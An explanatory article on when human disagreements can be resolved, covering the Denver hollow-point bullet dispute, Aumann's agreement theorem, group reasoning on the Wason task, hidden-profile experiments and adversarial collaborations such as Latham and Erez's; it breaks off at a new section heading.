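# When Human Disagreements Can Be Resolved: The Empirical Evidence

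## Kinds of disagreement and what it means to resolve one

People disagree when they hold views on the same question that cannot all be right, or when they want incompatible things done. Psychologists, economists, statisticians and political scientists have studied how such disputes end. Some have given groups a puzzle with one right answer and watched the discussion. Others have asked rival scientists to design an experiment together, polled experts in anonymous rounds, or brought random samples of voters together for a weekend of discussion. One dispute ends within minutes because somebody shows the others a proof, while another goes on for months among well-informed people who have read the same material. The subject matters wherever people must decide together under uncertainty, from medical guidelines to police equipment, and it matters for the oversight of artificial intelligence (AI),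 where people have to judge arguments from AI systems that may rely on knowledge the overseers lack.

### Convergence, resolution and accuracy

Convergence means that the parties' stated views get closer, for whatever reason. Resolution means that the parties reach the same view because of reasons or evidence that bear on the question. Accuracy is how close a view is to the truth. The three often go together, but they don't have to.

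In an invented example, four warehouse workers guess the weight of a crate that weighs 620 kilograms. They guess 400, 450, 500 and 640 kilograms, with an average error of about 133 kilograms. One of them, the foreman, guessed 450 and sounds sure of it, so the other three adopt that guess. The gap between the highest and lowest guess has shrunk from 240 kilograms to zero, which is complete convergence. But all four are now off by 170 kilograms, and the worker who guessed 640 has given up a good estimate. The disagreement has not been resolved, because nobody offered a reason.

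Suppose instead that the worker who guessed 640 wheels over a scale. Everyone reads 620 and accepts it, so the group now agrees and is right. Or suppose that somebody finds the delivery note, on which a clerk has mistyped the weight as 450. The workers now have a good reason to agree, but they are just as wrong as they were in the foreman's case. A researcher who recorded only the guesses before and after could not tell the foreman's case from the one with the delivery note.

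### Disagreements over words, facts, evidence and values

Whether anything like a scale is available depends on what the parties disagree about.

A verbal disagreement arises because people use the same word for different things. Two managers who argue over whether a hospital is full may agree on the number of empty beds and differ only on whether a bed without a nurse counts as available. Once they define "full", the dispute either disappears or turns into another one, such as whether to hire more nurses.

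A factual disagreement is about what is, was or will be the case. Some factual disagreements can be checked now, like the weight of the crate. Others can be checked only later, like a forecast for the year 2100, and the parties may have to act long before they know the answer. A claim can also be worded so that it can never be checked. Mazur (1981), in *Separating Disputes Over Facts from Disputes Over Values*, imagines an opponent of apple juice who argues that five gallons a year harm the human organism. This claim would be hard to refute before a panel of scientific judges, because it is intrinsically hard to show that something has no effect. The judges could test a claim that named the harm and its size.

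People can also disagree over how to weigh the same evidence. One reader trusts a large survey, another trusts a small experiment, and each thinks the other's preferred study is weak. In *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results*, MacCoun (1998) reviews cognitive and motivational mechanisms that lead people to interpret the same findings differently. He points out that not all such biases violate norms of good reasoning. For example, someone with strong prior grounds for a belief may be right to examine a surprising result more closely.

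A value disagreement is a dispute over what matters, or how much, and it can persist even when both sides agree on all the facts. New Hampshire Public Radio's *Science Can Quantify Risks, But It Can't Settle Policy* (2016) gives an example from the screening guidelines at the time. The American Cancer Society advised a 45-year-old woman with no symptoms and no history of breast cancer to begin routine mammograms, while the US Preventive Services Task Force advised her to wait about five more years. Two organizations with identical estimates of the benefits and risks could still have disagreed like this if one cared more about sparing women false alarms.

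### The Denver bullet dispute

Real disputes usually mix several of these kinds of disagreement, which can prolong them. A well-known attempt to separate the kinds within one dispute began in Denver, Colorado, in 1974. The police department wanted to replace its conventional round-nosed handgun bullets because it thought they were too weak to stop a person from firing back. Its chief recommended hollow-point bullets, which flatten on impact. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and minority groups objected that these were outlawed "dum-dum" bullets and caused worse injuries. Hearings followed, each side found ballistics experts to support it, and opponents proposed an *Ordinance to Prohibit the use of hollow-pointed ammunition by Denver Police* (1974).

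Part of the quarrel was over the meaning of "dum-dum." The Connecticut Civil Liberties Union's *Questions and Answers About Dum-Dum Bullets* (1974), a campaign pamphlet from another state, defines a dum-dum as any bullet that expands or flattens easily in the body, which includes hollow-points. Someone who used the word only for the military bullets first called dum-dums could accept every physical claim in the pamphlet and still reject the label for hollow-points. The label mattered because the legal ban and much of the horror were attached to it.

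The psychologists Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman, who published their study in 1976, thought the two sides had mixed a question of value (what should a police bullet accomplish?) with a question of fact (what does each bullet do?). *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making* (Dhami and Mumpower, 2018) describes how Hammond and Adelman separated the two questions. They first identified three properties that mattered to the policy makers: stopping effectiveness, the probability of serious injury, and the probability of harm to bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated each bullet on those properties, without having to say which bullet the city should buy. Finally, Hammond and Adelman combined the ratings, giving each property equal weight.

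Decision theorists had already worked out this kind of arithmetic. *Behavioral Decision Theory* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1977) gives the standard form, in which option *j* scores Σ *wᵢuᵢⱼ*, where *wᵢ* is the importance of dimension *i* and *uᵢⱼ* is how well the option does on it. Invented ratings, on which 100 is best, show what the weights can and cannot change.

| Bullet | Stopping | Avoiding serious injury | Sparing bystanders | Score with equal weights | Score with 70% on stopping, 15% on each of the others |
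|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| A | 60 | 55 | 55 | 57 | 59 |
| B | 90 | 20 | 25 | 45 | 70 |

The choice between A and B depends on values. A is better if all dimensions are weighted equally, and B is better if stopping is weighted heavily. But A beats the current bullet on every dimension, so it is better than the current bullet whatever the weights.

In Denver, the two sides of a dispute over police bullets had been arguing as if more stopping power had to mean more injury. Hammond and Adelman found a bullet that experts rated as having "greater stopping effectiveness" than the one then in use, and as less likely to injure or to threaten bystanders. If the ratings were right, nobody who cared about those three things had a reason to prefer the old bullet, however much they differed over which mattered most. The police department and the city council both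 accepted the new bullet, and the police put it into service.

The disagreement about values was not resolved. Equal weighting was less neutral than it looks, because the experts' ratings for injury and for risk to bystanders rose and fell almost perfectly together. Two thirds of the total weight therefore fell on what was, in the ratings, nearly a single consideration. A police officer who cared most about stopping an attacker could fairly have objected to using those weights to choose among the new bullets.

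The list of dimensions also left out some of the opponents' concerns. According to the Connecticut Civil Liberties Union, police should not use a weapon on Americans in peacetime that international law forbids in war, an objection that rating wounds cannot resolve. The pamphlet also warned that such bullets might stir up hostility against the police and endanger officers shot with their own guns. Slovic and colleagues think it obvious that leaving out an important attribute can seriously alter the result of such an analysis, although they cite one study of apartment choices in which two partly different lists led to similar preferences.

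The factual question also remained open. Jordan Paust (1975), a law professor, opposed the "new proposed Denver bullet" in a November letter to the Colorado ACLU, *Letter from Paust to Town RE*. He calculated that the bullet would transfer about 290 foot-pounds of energy to the body, some 3.6 times as much as a normal .38 Special round, and he used energy transfer to measure a wound's severity. Paust does not mention Hammond and Adelman, and only the date and subject connect his letter to their bullet. If it is the same bullet, his claim seems to contradict theirs, but both could be true because they used different baselines. Hammond and Adelman compared the new bullet with the one Denver's police already carried, which by Paust's own figures could also transfer up to 3.6 times the energy of a normal round.

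The experts' evidence was also recent. The Washington Post's *A Police Surgeon on Hollow Point Bullets* (1975) recounts how police surgeons in Washington had begun an urgent study two years earlier because of rumours about mutilating wounds. *An Evaluation of Police Handgun Ammunition*, by LESL, a laboratory of the National Bureau of Standards, records that the federal government commissioned its own comparison of police ammunition only in September 1973. Paust cited a federal index of incapacitation in his letter, but a later critique in the records of the US Office of Justice Programs attributes that index to "flawed theories". The index treated the temporary cavity that a bullet opens as the cause of incapacitation, although most human tissue stretches and recovers. Specialists could therefore agree on a measure and all be mistaken. This does not show that the Denver ratings were wrong,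 but Dhami and Mumpower report no data on later shootings that would test them.

Dhami and Mumpower report Adelman's later rule that, in such cases, policy makers should be responsible for the value judgements and technical experts for the factual ones, with a third, explicit step to combine them. The rule is good for finding out what people are arguing about, but facts and values are harder to separate than it suggests. Heather Douglas, in an essay against the ideal of value-free science, observes that even when scientists record events as data, they must choose how to characterise them. Somebody had to decide which wounds count as "serious", and that decision is partly a value judgement.

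### Why lasting factual disagreement is a puzzle

A short proof in statistics makes it puzzling that people still differ about the facts once they have cleared up their words and set their values aside. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Robert Aumann (1976) considered two people with the same prior, meaning that they would assign the same probabilities if they had the same information. Each then learns something different and arrives at a new probability for some event. Aumann proved that if these new probabilities are common knowledge, they must be equal. Common knowledge is a strong condition because each person must know both probabilities, know that the other knows them, and so on without end.

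Aumann's illustration uses a coin of unknown bias. Two people start by treating every possible bias as equally likely. Each makes one private toss; the first sees heads and the second sees tails. The first now puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, the second at 1/3. They tell each other only these numbers. Each can then work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. In a passage that Econlib reproduces, the economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson describe another person's opinion as "a powerful summary of everything that person knows".

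The exchange can take longer if the listener does not know how many tosses the other person's number is based on. Three heads in four tosses also lead to 2/3, so the listener cannot tell how much weight to give that number. The two then revise their numbers, announce the new ones and revise again. Aumann's result implies that they continue until the numbers match.

Two people can know each other's probabilities and still disagree, as another of Aumann's examples shows. Suppose there are four equally likely states of the world, numbered 1 to 4, and Ann and Bob are estimating the probability of "state 1 or state 4". Ann can tell only whether the state is in the pair 1–2 or the pair 3–4, and Bob can tell only whether it is state 4. The true state is 1. Ann's probability is 1/2, Bob's is 1/3, and each can work out the other's. But Bob cannot rule out state 3, in which Ann would not know whether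 his probability was 1/3 or 1. He therefore cannot be sure that she knows his probability, and they continue to disagree. If Bob says "one third", both know that state 4 is ruled out. If Ann then repeats "one half", Bob can also rule out state 3, because her probability would have fallen to zero in that state. His probability then becomes 1/2, the same as hers.

The proof assumes a good deal, and people in real disputes depart from most of it:

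- Equal priors. The economist John Harsanyi had argued that rational people can differ only because their information differs. Aumann conceded that people who respect each other's opinions "nevertheless disagree heartily", which might count against that view.
- Faultless updating. Slovic and colleagues found in their review that people are overconfident on all but very easy tasks. Experienced weather forecasters, on their usual work, gave probabilities that matched how often things happened; "Everybody else stinks." Suspicion alone can do the damage here, since a person who thinks that the other side reasons badly has grounds to discount its opinion.
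- Common knowledge of opinions. In Aumann's account two people get there by telling each other their probabilities and trusting each other. Advocates at a public hearing do neither reliably.
- A single, well-defined event. The theorem concerns the probability of one event that both people understand in the same way, so verbal and value disagreements fall outside it.

How to respond to a disagreement depends on which assumption has failed. If people disagree because they hold different information or distrust each other's reports, a better procedure for exchanging opinions should bring them together. Aumann named the Delphi technique, in which experts answer in repeated rounds, as a practical way to do this. If people differ in their priors, he saw little sense in trying to reconcile them. Under the theorem, people's probabilities will be equal but not necessarily accurate, so the two coin-tossers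 end at 1/2 even if the coin lands heads nine times in ten.

Four questions let us compare disputes as different as a logic puzzle and a forecast of human extinction. The first is what the dispute was about and what kind of dispute it was. The second is what check both sides accepted before they knew the result. In some disputes the check is a proof, and demonstrability is high, meaning that someone who has the right answer can show the others that it is right by standards they already accept. In others, the best the parties can do is look for a crux, a question whose answer would substantially change a party's view on the main dispute. The third question is how far views moved, and whether reasons moved them. The fourth is whether the parties ended up closer to the truth, where anyone can tell.

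## Logic puzzles: when one person can show the others the answer

Disagreements about logic puzzles are about as simple as factual disagreements can be. The words are clear, nobody's values are at stake and everyone has the same information, yet people give different answers, and often most of them are wrong. The experimenter knows the right answer, so can easily tell whether a group that comes to agree has moved towards the truth.

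### The four-card problem

The psychologist Peter Wason devised the best-known puzzle of this kind, the Wason selection task, in the 1960s. Four cards lie on a table, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show A, K, 4 and 7. Somebody claims that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Which cards must you turn over to find out whether the claim is true?

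Many people choose A and 4, which *The effect of diversity on group decision-making* (2024) describes as "intuitive but wrong". One explanation is that people pick the cards the rule mentions. The right choice is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number can break the rule. The A might have an odd number on its back, and the 7 might have a vowel. Nothing on the back of the 4 or the K could break the rule.

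A group member who has seen this can prove it to the rest in a minute. She asks them to imagine turning over the 7 and finding an A. They already accept that a vowel with an odd number breaks the rule, so they have to admit that the 7 matters. Then she asks whether a K behind the 4 would break the rule. The others don't need to trust her or know formal logic.

In 1998, David Moshman and Molly Geil had students discuss the problem in small groups. Between 70% and 80% then solved it, compared with 10% to 20% of people working alone, according to *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (Trouche, Sander and Mercier, 2014).

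Groups sometimes succeed even when no member began with the right answer. Georgi Karadzhov and colleagues collected 500 online chats in which two to five people discussed the cards. Their paper, *DeliData* (2021), reports that 64% of groups did better after the discussion than their members had done alone. In 43.8% of the groups that produced a correct final answer, nobody had solved the problem beforehand. One person may doubt that the 4 needs turning over while another wonders whether the 7 does, and together they can work out the proof.

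These online groups were much less successful than Moshman and Geil's, however. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) rescored 100 of them and found that 24 had ended in complete agreement, 13 of those on the wrong cards. This measure is strict, because about a fifth of the participants never posted a message and one silent member's old answer was enough to prevent unanimity. About half the groups agreed when only submitted answers are counted. But the low figure also reflects a real limit on persuasion, since a proof can't persuade somebody who isn't following the conversation.

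Shao then gave the participants' starting answers to groups of language-model agents and let them discuss the same puzzle. With the model in reasoning mode, 96% of the groups reached full agreement, mostly on the right cards. When Shao replaced the letters and numbers with words such as "maple" and "candle", nearly all the groups still agreed, but 74% of them agreed on a wrong answer.

### What makes an answer demonstrable

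Patrick Laughlin and Alan Ellis set out four conditions for demonstrability in 1986:

1. The group agrees on a verbal or mathematical system in which to work.
2. There is enough information to find the answer within that system. A single equation with two unknowns fails this test.
3. The members who are wrong can recognise the right answer when somebody proposes it.
4. The member who is right has the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it to the others.

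The third and fourth conditions depend on the people as much as on the problem, so an answer may be demonstrable in one group and not in another. A jury may be unable to follow a long proof that convinces specialists, although computers can now check some proofs that are too long for anyone to follow.

People can learn the answer from one another without cooperating. In *Collective Induction Without Cooperation*, Boris Maciejovsky and David Budescu replaced face-to-face discussion of the Wason task with competitive auctions, in which the participants' interests conflicted. People learned as much as they did in ordinary groups. Maciejovsky and Budescu attribute this to pooled information and feedback from the payoffs.

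Laughlin and other researchers also asked how many correct members a group needs to reach the right answer. They compared groups' answers with the predictions of simple rules. Under "truth wins", one correct member is enough. Under "truth-supported wins", that member needs at least one other who is also correct. Under majority rule, the group adopts the answer most members hold, whether or not it is correct.

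The choice of rule makes a large difference on hard problems. Suppose that five people each have a 15% chance of solving a puzzle alone. If the group needs only one member to solve it, as "truth wins" assumes, it will succeed 56% of the time (1 − 0.85⁵). If it needs at least two, it will succeed 16% of the time, and if it needs at least three, only 3%. Moshman and Geil's groups did even better than the 56% that "truth wins" would predict, which fits the finding that some groups work out the answer together.

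Arithmetic is near the top of the scale, and "truth wins" describes it well. Vocabulary is lower, because someone who knows what "lugubrious" means can't prove it from anything the others accept. Without a dictionary, it helps a good deal if a second person confirms the meaning. Laughlin's groups usually needed such support on vocabulary questions.

When a group tries to work out a hidden rule from examples, a member with the right answer also seems to need an ally. Laughlin, VanderStoep and Hollingshead (1991), in *Collective Versus Individual Induction*, found that groups of four proposed correct rules about as well as the second-best of four people working alone, but rejected implausible rules as well as the best. This makes sense because a single counterexample can disprove a rule, while no number of confirming examples can prove it.

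Correct estimates are even harder to demonstrate. Someone who correctly guesses the weight of a crate by eye can't show that the guess is good, and groups may do better to average their guesses than to argue about them. Trouche and colleagues note that on questions of perception and general knowledge, weighting each person's answer by their confidence can reproduce the outcome of group discussion. Matters of taste are the least demonstrable because they have no correct answer, and groups tend to go with the majority.

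### Arguments or confidence

A group may adopt the right answer for a bad reason. People who solve a puzzle tend to be a little more confident, and the others might defer to whoever sounds most confident, as the warehouse workers did with their foreman. Trouche and colleagues cite an example from an experiment in which pairs solved easy mathematical problems. In 12 pairs the more confident person was wrong, and seven of those pairs adopted the wrong answer.

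To separate the two effects, Trouche and colleagues gave people written arguments without indicating how confident the writers were. In one puzzle, Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The answer is yes. If Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, who isn't; if she is unmarried, Paul is looking at her. Most people answer that there isn't enough information, because they don't know whether Linda is married.

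In the main online experiment, 166 people gave the usual wrong answer and then read an earlier participant's short argument for the right one. Of these, 65 (39%) changed their minds, and 62 of the 65 could then justify the new answer properly. None of the 19 people who had started with the right answer gave it up after reading an argument for the wrong one. Among those who began with the wrong answer, the more confident people were no less likely to switch. In the more confident half, 42% switched, compared with 36% in the less confident half, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

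To check whether the argument merely sounded clever, the researchers changed the question to whether a married person was looking at another *married* person, which made "cannot be determined" the correct answer and the same argument invalid. Only one of the 26 people who had answered correctly switched, so people were responding to the logic and not just to the wording.

Trouche and colleagues then had Swiss students discuss the original puzzle face to face. The share who had the right answer rose from 22% to 63%. Eleven groups had at least one correct member at the start, and all eleven adopted the right answer, including five in which one correct member faced peers who all agreed on the same wrong answer. In four of the eleven, the most confident member had the wrong answer. Afterwards, 39% of the students, working alone, solved two new puzzles. They could not have done this just by remembering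 to say yes, because the correct answer to one of the puzzles was "cannot be determined".

The record of eleven out of eleven does not count one group that had a correct member but rejected the answer. The group argued that widowers or people in civil unions may be neither "married" nor "not married". The researchers considered this defensible and excluded it. The group and the experimenters disagreed about what "married" meant, so Laughlin and Ellis's first condition did not hold.

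Confidence mattered more in one of the experiments with French ten-year-olds. On two arithmetic problems, the right answer prevailed in 14 of the 15 groups where someone had found it. On a third, about a stamp collector's purchases and sales, it prevailed in only 8 of 13. The children who solved that problem had good reasons for their answer but often failed to convince a confident classmate. Trouche and colleagues suggest that they may have found it hard to contradict confident classmates. In *Strategic demonstration of problem solutions by groups*, Aramovich and Larson (2013) similarly found that adults who were the only ones in their group with the right answer, but felt unsure of it, tended to keep it to themselves.

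### How an unpopular answer spreads

When a group is too large for the person with the proof to talk to everyone, the people she convinces have to convince others. *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs* (Claidière, Trouche and Mercier, 2017) tested this with twelve classes of about 19 students each in Lyon. Besides the puzzle about Paul and Linda, the students had to work out the price of a ball if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The answer is 5 cents, but most people say 10. After working alone for a few minutes, six classes could discuss the problem with their neighbours, while the other six could only look at their neighbours' answers.

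The right answer spread quickly in the classes that talked, in one case starting with 2 of 14 students and in another with 3 of 24. In the silent classes, seeing other people's answers did not speed up progress. But talking did not help a class where nobody had the right answer when the discussion began, and that class was still wrong at the end.

Arguments also stayed persuasive when people passed them on. Claidière and colleagues showed people a correct argument about Paul and Linda, asked those it convinced to write their own, showed these to new people, and repeated this until they had eight generations. The last arguments were about as persuasive as the first. People rebuilt the argument rather than copying what they had read. In a follow-up, 26 people changed their minds after reading an incomplete argument, and 18 of them then wrote a complete one.

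Hearing what the majority or an authority believed changed far fewer minds than hearing an argument. When the researchers told people that 45 of 50 earlier participants had answered "yes", without giving a reason, nobody changed their mind. When the experimenters announced the correct answer, 39% of those who had it wrong accepted it, compared with 78% when they added an argument. Only 7 of the 22 people who had accepted it on authority alone could explain why it was right, so most had no argument to pass on. Mercier et al. (2019), in *Obstacles to the spread of unintuitive beliefs*, found the same weakness with a perceptual task. Most participants adopted an expert's answer after seeing evidence of the expert's skill, but only a minority of those mentioned that skill when they tried to persuade someone else.

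Claidière and colleagues also built a simple model of how far an argument can travel. Suppose that 10% of people solve a puzzle unaided, and everyone else hears one argument from a random member of the previous generation. Let *T* be the chance that a correct argument convinces someone and leaves them able to repeat it. The share *p* of people with the correct argument then settles where

*p* = 0.1 + 0.9*Tp*.

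If *T* is 90%, *p* is 53%. In one of the experiments, though, *T* was only about a third for a complete written argument, which gives a *p* of 14%, hardly more than the share of people who would have solved the puzzle anyway. Hearing more arguments helps a lot. If everyone hears four, a *T* of 50% is enough for a *p* of 53%. This may partly explain why discussion works so much better than a single written argument, since people in a discussion can hear several arguments and ask about the step they don't follow.

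### When nobody holds the whole argument

In all of these puzzles, each person has all the information needed to find the answer. But committee members often each know something that the others don't. Psychologists call this a hidden profile if the facts taken together favour one option but each member's own facts favour another.

Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four students to choose among three candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, and the other candidates each had four good and four bad. When every member read the full profiles, 83% of groups chose A. In other groups, each member saw only two of A's good points (a different two for each person) and all four bad ones. Only 18% of these groups chose A, even though they could have put the full profile together by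 talking and Stasser and Titus had warned them that other members might know things they didn't.

In discussion, the students gave each other reasons and came closer to agreement, but they moved further from the candidate whom the evidence as a whole supported. In the groups whose information favoured candidate B, support for B rose from 61% before the discussion to 75% after it. Members afterwards remembered more of the winner's good points, most of which they had all known from the start.

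Stasser and Titus were careful to call A the "best" candidate, not the correct one. Choosing a president is a matter of judgement, and a student could reasonably have cared more about one bad point than several good ones, so the experiment does not show that groups miss strictly demonstrable answers. But the pattern has held up in later work. A meta-analysis of 65 studies by Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) found that groups talked much more about shared than unshared information, and found the correct solution less often when the information was divided. Groups of language models repeat many of these failures, according to *Consilience* (2026).

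Getting people to share more information is only part of the remedy. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt gave people partial information, then the record of a discussion in which all the facts came out. Even then, hardly anyone found the best option. Their explanation is that people judge new information in light of the preference they already have.

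Groups may decide better if their members disagree at the outset. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, in *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, studied 135 groups of three and found that dissent before the discussion improved decisions. Stasser and Titus had found no such benefit when they split their groups between the two weaker candidates. The seven of their groups that chose A despite the divided information all had at least two members who favoured A from the start. This looks much more like "truth-supported wins" than "truth wins".

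A recent experiment used a problem with a more demonstrable answer. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) told 138 groups of three that the correct candidate for a faculty job was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings, so anyone who had all the ratings could identify that candidate by counting. Only 32.6% of the unaided groups agreed on the right candidate. Six of that candidate's ratings were each known to only one member, and the unaided groups mentioned an average of 1.7 of them.

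Other groups had help from a language model that did not know the ratings. It summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued for an alternative when agreement came too quickly. Of these groups, 56.5% succeeded, whether the model wrote to the whole group or to each member privately. Better sharing of the private ratings explains only part of the improvement, because groups mentioned significantly more of them (2.3) only when the model addressed everyone, yet both versions did equally well. Both versions also made unanimity much more common, and a group counted as correct only if all three members chose the right candidate. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from groups in which two members already had the right answer and the third changed their mind.

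## The goal-setting dispute: rival psychologists design joint experiments

Scientists who have published opposite findings often share much less than people arguing over the four cards, who already share the logic that settles the matter. Each side has data and can find fault with the other's methods, and another experiment by one side rarely impresses the other. In the 1980s two psychologists in this position, Gary Latham and Miriam Erez, agreed to design the next experiments together. Psychologists now call such a study an adversarial collaboration, and theirs seems to have been the first published in the field.

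Latham and Erez disagreed about whether people work harder for goals they have helped to set. This matters to managers because consulting staff takes longer than announcing a target. Latham held that helping to set a goal made little difference to people's commitment or performance, while Erez held that people who discussed a goal in a group and accepted it were more committed and performed better. Both had support from earlier experiments.

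They asked Edwin Locke, a leading researcher on goals, to act as mediator. The three published the outcome in 1988 as *Resolving Scientific Disputes by the Joint Design of Crucial Experiments by the Antagonists*. Christopher Castille describes the process in a column for the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP).

### Finding out what differed

Latham and Erez first reviewed each other's studies. Then, with Locke present, they tried to think of every difference in procedure that might explain their different results. Some of these had never occurred to either of them, and some were hard to find in print, because journal articles rarely describe a procedure in full. They then tested these possible explanations in joint experiments.

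| Possible cause | Latham's studies | Erez's studies | Effect in the joint experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to people given a goal | Friendly, with a reason | Brief | Main cause of the conflict |
| Importance of the task | Real jobs, brainstorming | Simulated scheduling, rating job descriptions | Little or none |
| Form of participation | One person with a supervisor or experimenter | Groups of five or six | Little or none |
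| Culture and values | United States and Canada | Israel | Little or none |
| Two-phase design | Not used | Used to vary how hard the goal was | Little or none |
| Difficulty of the goal | Difficult but attainable | Sometimes very high | On commitment, not performance |
| Setting a personal goal first | Not used | Half the subjects did so | On commitment, not performance |
| Remarks to build confidence | Not used | Only for people who helped set the goal | On commitment, not performance |
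| Telling people to reject goals they disliked | Not used | Used | On commitment, not performance |

Several of these differences could have misled a careful reader of either side's work. For example, if only the people who help set a goal are told they can reach it, their extra commitment may come from the encouragement. People who have just chosen their own goal may also resent an experimenter who replaces it with a much higher one. In that case, the comparison measures their annoyance as well as the effect of having no say.

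Latham and Erez each designed and directed two experiments, and research assistants ran the sessions. The two psychologists had planned two experiments in total, with an agreement to add two more if necessary, and they did all four.

The main cause was a few sentences in the instructions. After a practice session, Erez told subjects what score to reach and how many minutes they had. Latham thanked his subjects for coming, told them why the company had hired the researchers, and added that the goal was "difficult but attainable". The monograph calls the first style "tell" and the second "tell and sell". People given a goal in the "tell and sell" style were as committed as people who had helped set one, and performed as well. People who were only told the goal did worse.

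A hypothetical example shows how this could keep a dispute going. Suppose people complete 20 tasks an hour if someone curtly tells them the goal, 26 if someone explains it, and 26 if they help set it. Latham compares the second group with the third and finds no difference. Erez compares the first with the third and finds a difference of six tasks an hour. Both have measured correctly, so repeating their own experiments would give each of them the same result and only make them more confident.

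The dispute was therefore partly verbal, although neither side had noticed. Both wrote about "assigned" goals but meant different treatments. Defining the term would not have settled the dispute, because nobody could know that this difference mattered, and that the difference between Israel and North America did not, until they had varied the instructions within one set of experiments.

### What Latham and Erez still disputed

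The psychologists agreed on the main explanation but still disagreed on some points, including how much some of the smaller effects mattered in practice. Four of the factors had changed people's commitment without changing their performance. A manager who cares only about output could ignore these factors, but one who worries about staff quietly giving up on their targets could not. More experiments on the same tasks would not settle the question, because the answer depends partly on what the manager values.

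They also disagreed about whether the effect of telling subjects to reject goals was an artefact, meaning one that the experimenter creates and that reveals little about ordinary work. Few bosses invite their staff to refuse a target. If the invitation lowers commitment to assigned goals, the experiment may exaggerate the benefit of participation. But employees can privately reject a goal without anyone's permission, and an experiment in which everyone accepts the goal can't show what happens when they do. The data could show that the instruction had an effect, but not whether the experiment was more like a workplace with it or without it.

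The three researchers dealt with this by writing separate comments at the end of the joint paper. They also reported mistakes the experimenters had made, which Castille considers almost unique in a journal article. Latham called the work "science at its best", and Locke was struck by how much procedures could differ among people supposedly studying the same thing. Both men were judging their own project, but the explanation is persuasive because it accounts for both sets of earlier results without assuming that either researcher was careless.

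### How an adversarial collaboration works

Later collaborations have followed much the same course, with some additions. *Bioethics and the value of disagreement* reduces the procedure to four steps: identify the precise disagreement, agree on what evidence would resolve it, gather that evidence together, and publish whatever it shows. Experience has added some detail:

1. The rivals choose a mediator, or arbiter, whom both sides trust. The arbiter settles disputes over the design and keeps a record of what each side has agreed to.
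2. They list the claims on which they differ, along with any differences in method or wording that might explain the conflict.
3. They design a test that both consider fair. Each side writes down what it predicts and what it would conclude from each result, preferably in a public preregistration.
4. Somebody other than the rivals collects or analyses the data, if possible. Latham and Erez directed their own experiments, but many later teams have handed over at least part of this work.
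5. They accept in advance that the first study may be inconclusive, and each side may propose another.
6. They publish together, and state separately whatever they still dispute.

The step that allows each side another experiment comes from *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001), the paper that gave adversarial collaboration its name. The three researchers believed they had invented the method, but a few months later they published an *Erratum* (2001) because Locke had told them that the method, "though good, is not new".

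### Why Kahneman wanted an alternative to published quarrels

Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who won the Nobel prize in economics, came to dislike the way scientific controversies are usually conducted, through a published critique, a reply and a rejoinder. In *Adversarial Collaboration*, a lecture for the website Edge, he calls this "angry science". The critic typically caricatures the opponent's position, refutes its weakest argument and declares victory. Hardly anyone concedes a point. Kahneman found the experience demeaning and eventually stopped answering hostile papers.

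Kahneman did not expect joint experiments to change many minds. About forty years before the lecture, he and his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman, had disagreed about the role of attention in a visual effect. He would design an experiment and get her to agree that a certain result would contradict her theory. When the result came out as he had predicted, she would find a plausible way to reconcile it with her view within minutes. When she finally designed a test of his theory and the result went against him, he did the same. He called this the "15 IQ point benefit" because people seemed much cleverer once they had an unwelcome result to explain.

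His explanation is that reasoning forwards from a theory is harder than reasoning backwards from a result. Before the experiment, a theorist finds it hard to think of an extra assumption that would let her theory survive a result she doesn't expect, so she provisionally concedes that the test is fair. Once the result is in, she knows what the assumption must explain and can often find one. She isn't necessarily being dishonest, and the new assumption may be true, which is a good reason to allow a second experiment to test it.

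The collaboration with Ralph Hertwig needed this provision. It concerned a puzzle about a woman called Linda, whose description makes her sound like a feminist. Many people judge it more likely that Linda is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Hertwig claimed that the error disappears if people estimate how many women out of a hundred fit each category. He also thought some people took "bank tellers and feminists" to include anyone who was either, in which case giving the larger number is not a mistake. He proposed two clearer phrases, and Kahneman disputed his prediction for one of them.

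According to the abstract of *Do frequency representations eliminate conjunction effects?*, asking for frequencies did not by itself remove the error with any of the phrases, but the error disappeared with Hertwig's phrases once the experimenters took out the filler items, the unrelated descriptions that surrounded the two of interest. Each side got partial support, and they interpreted the findings differently. Even when two rivals and an arbiter agree on what happened in their experiment, later experiments may turn out differently, and this shared result has not held up especially well. FORRT's database of replications lists a 2021 replication as mixed: people again made the error about Linda, the researchers found no support for the idea that an ambiguous "and" explained it, and a similar puzzle about a man called James probably failed to replicate.

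All three of Kahneman's joint experimental projects ended in what he calls messy results, with wrong predictions on both sides. He came to think this was desirable. Researchers working alone tend to pick experiments that will probably support them, often without noticing. In a joint project, each opponent pushes for experiments the other would rather avoid, which exposes weaknesses in both theories. Other scientists can then see which theory needs more and more rescuing, even if its author can't.

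Kahneman also worked for six or seven years with Gary Klein, who admired the expert intuition that Kahneman distrusted. Their stated views converged, and they agreed on three conditions under which people should trust an expert's intuition. But they kept the tastes that had drawn them to opposite sides of the question. Klein still enjoyed stories in which bureaucratic rules lead to stupid mistakes, and Kahneman preferred those in which smug experts fail embarrassingly.

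### Income and happiness

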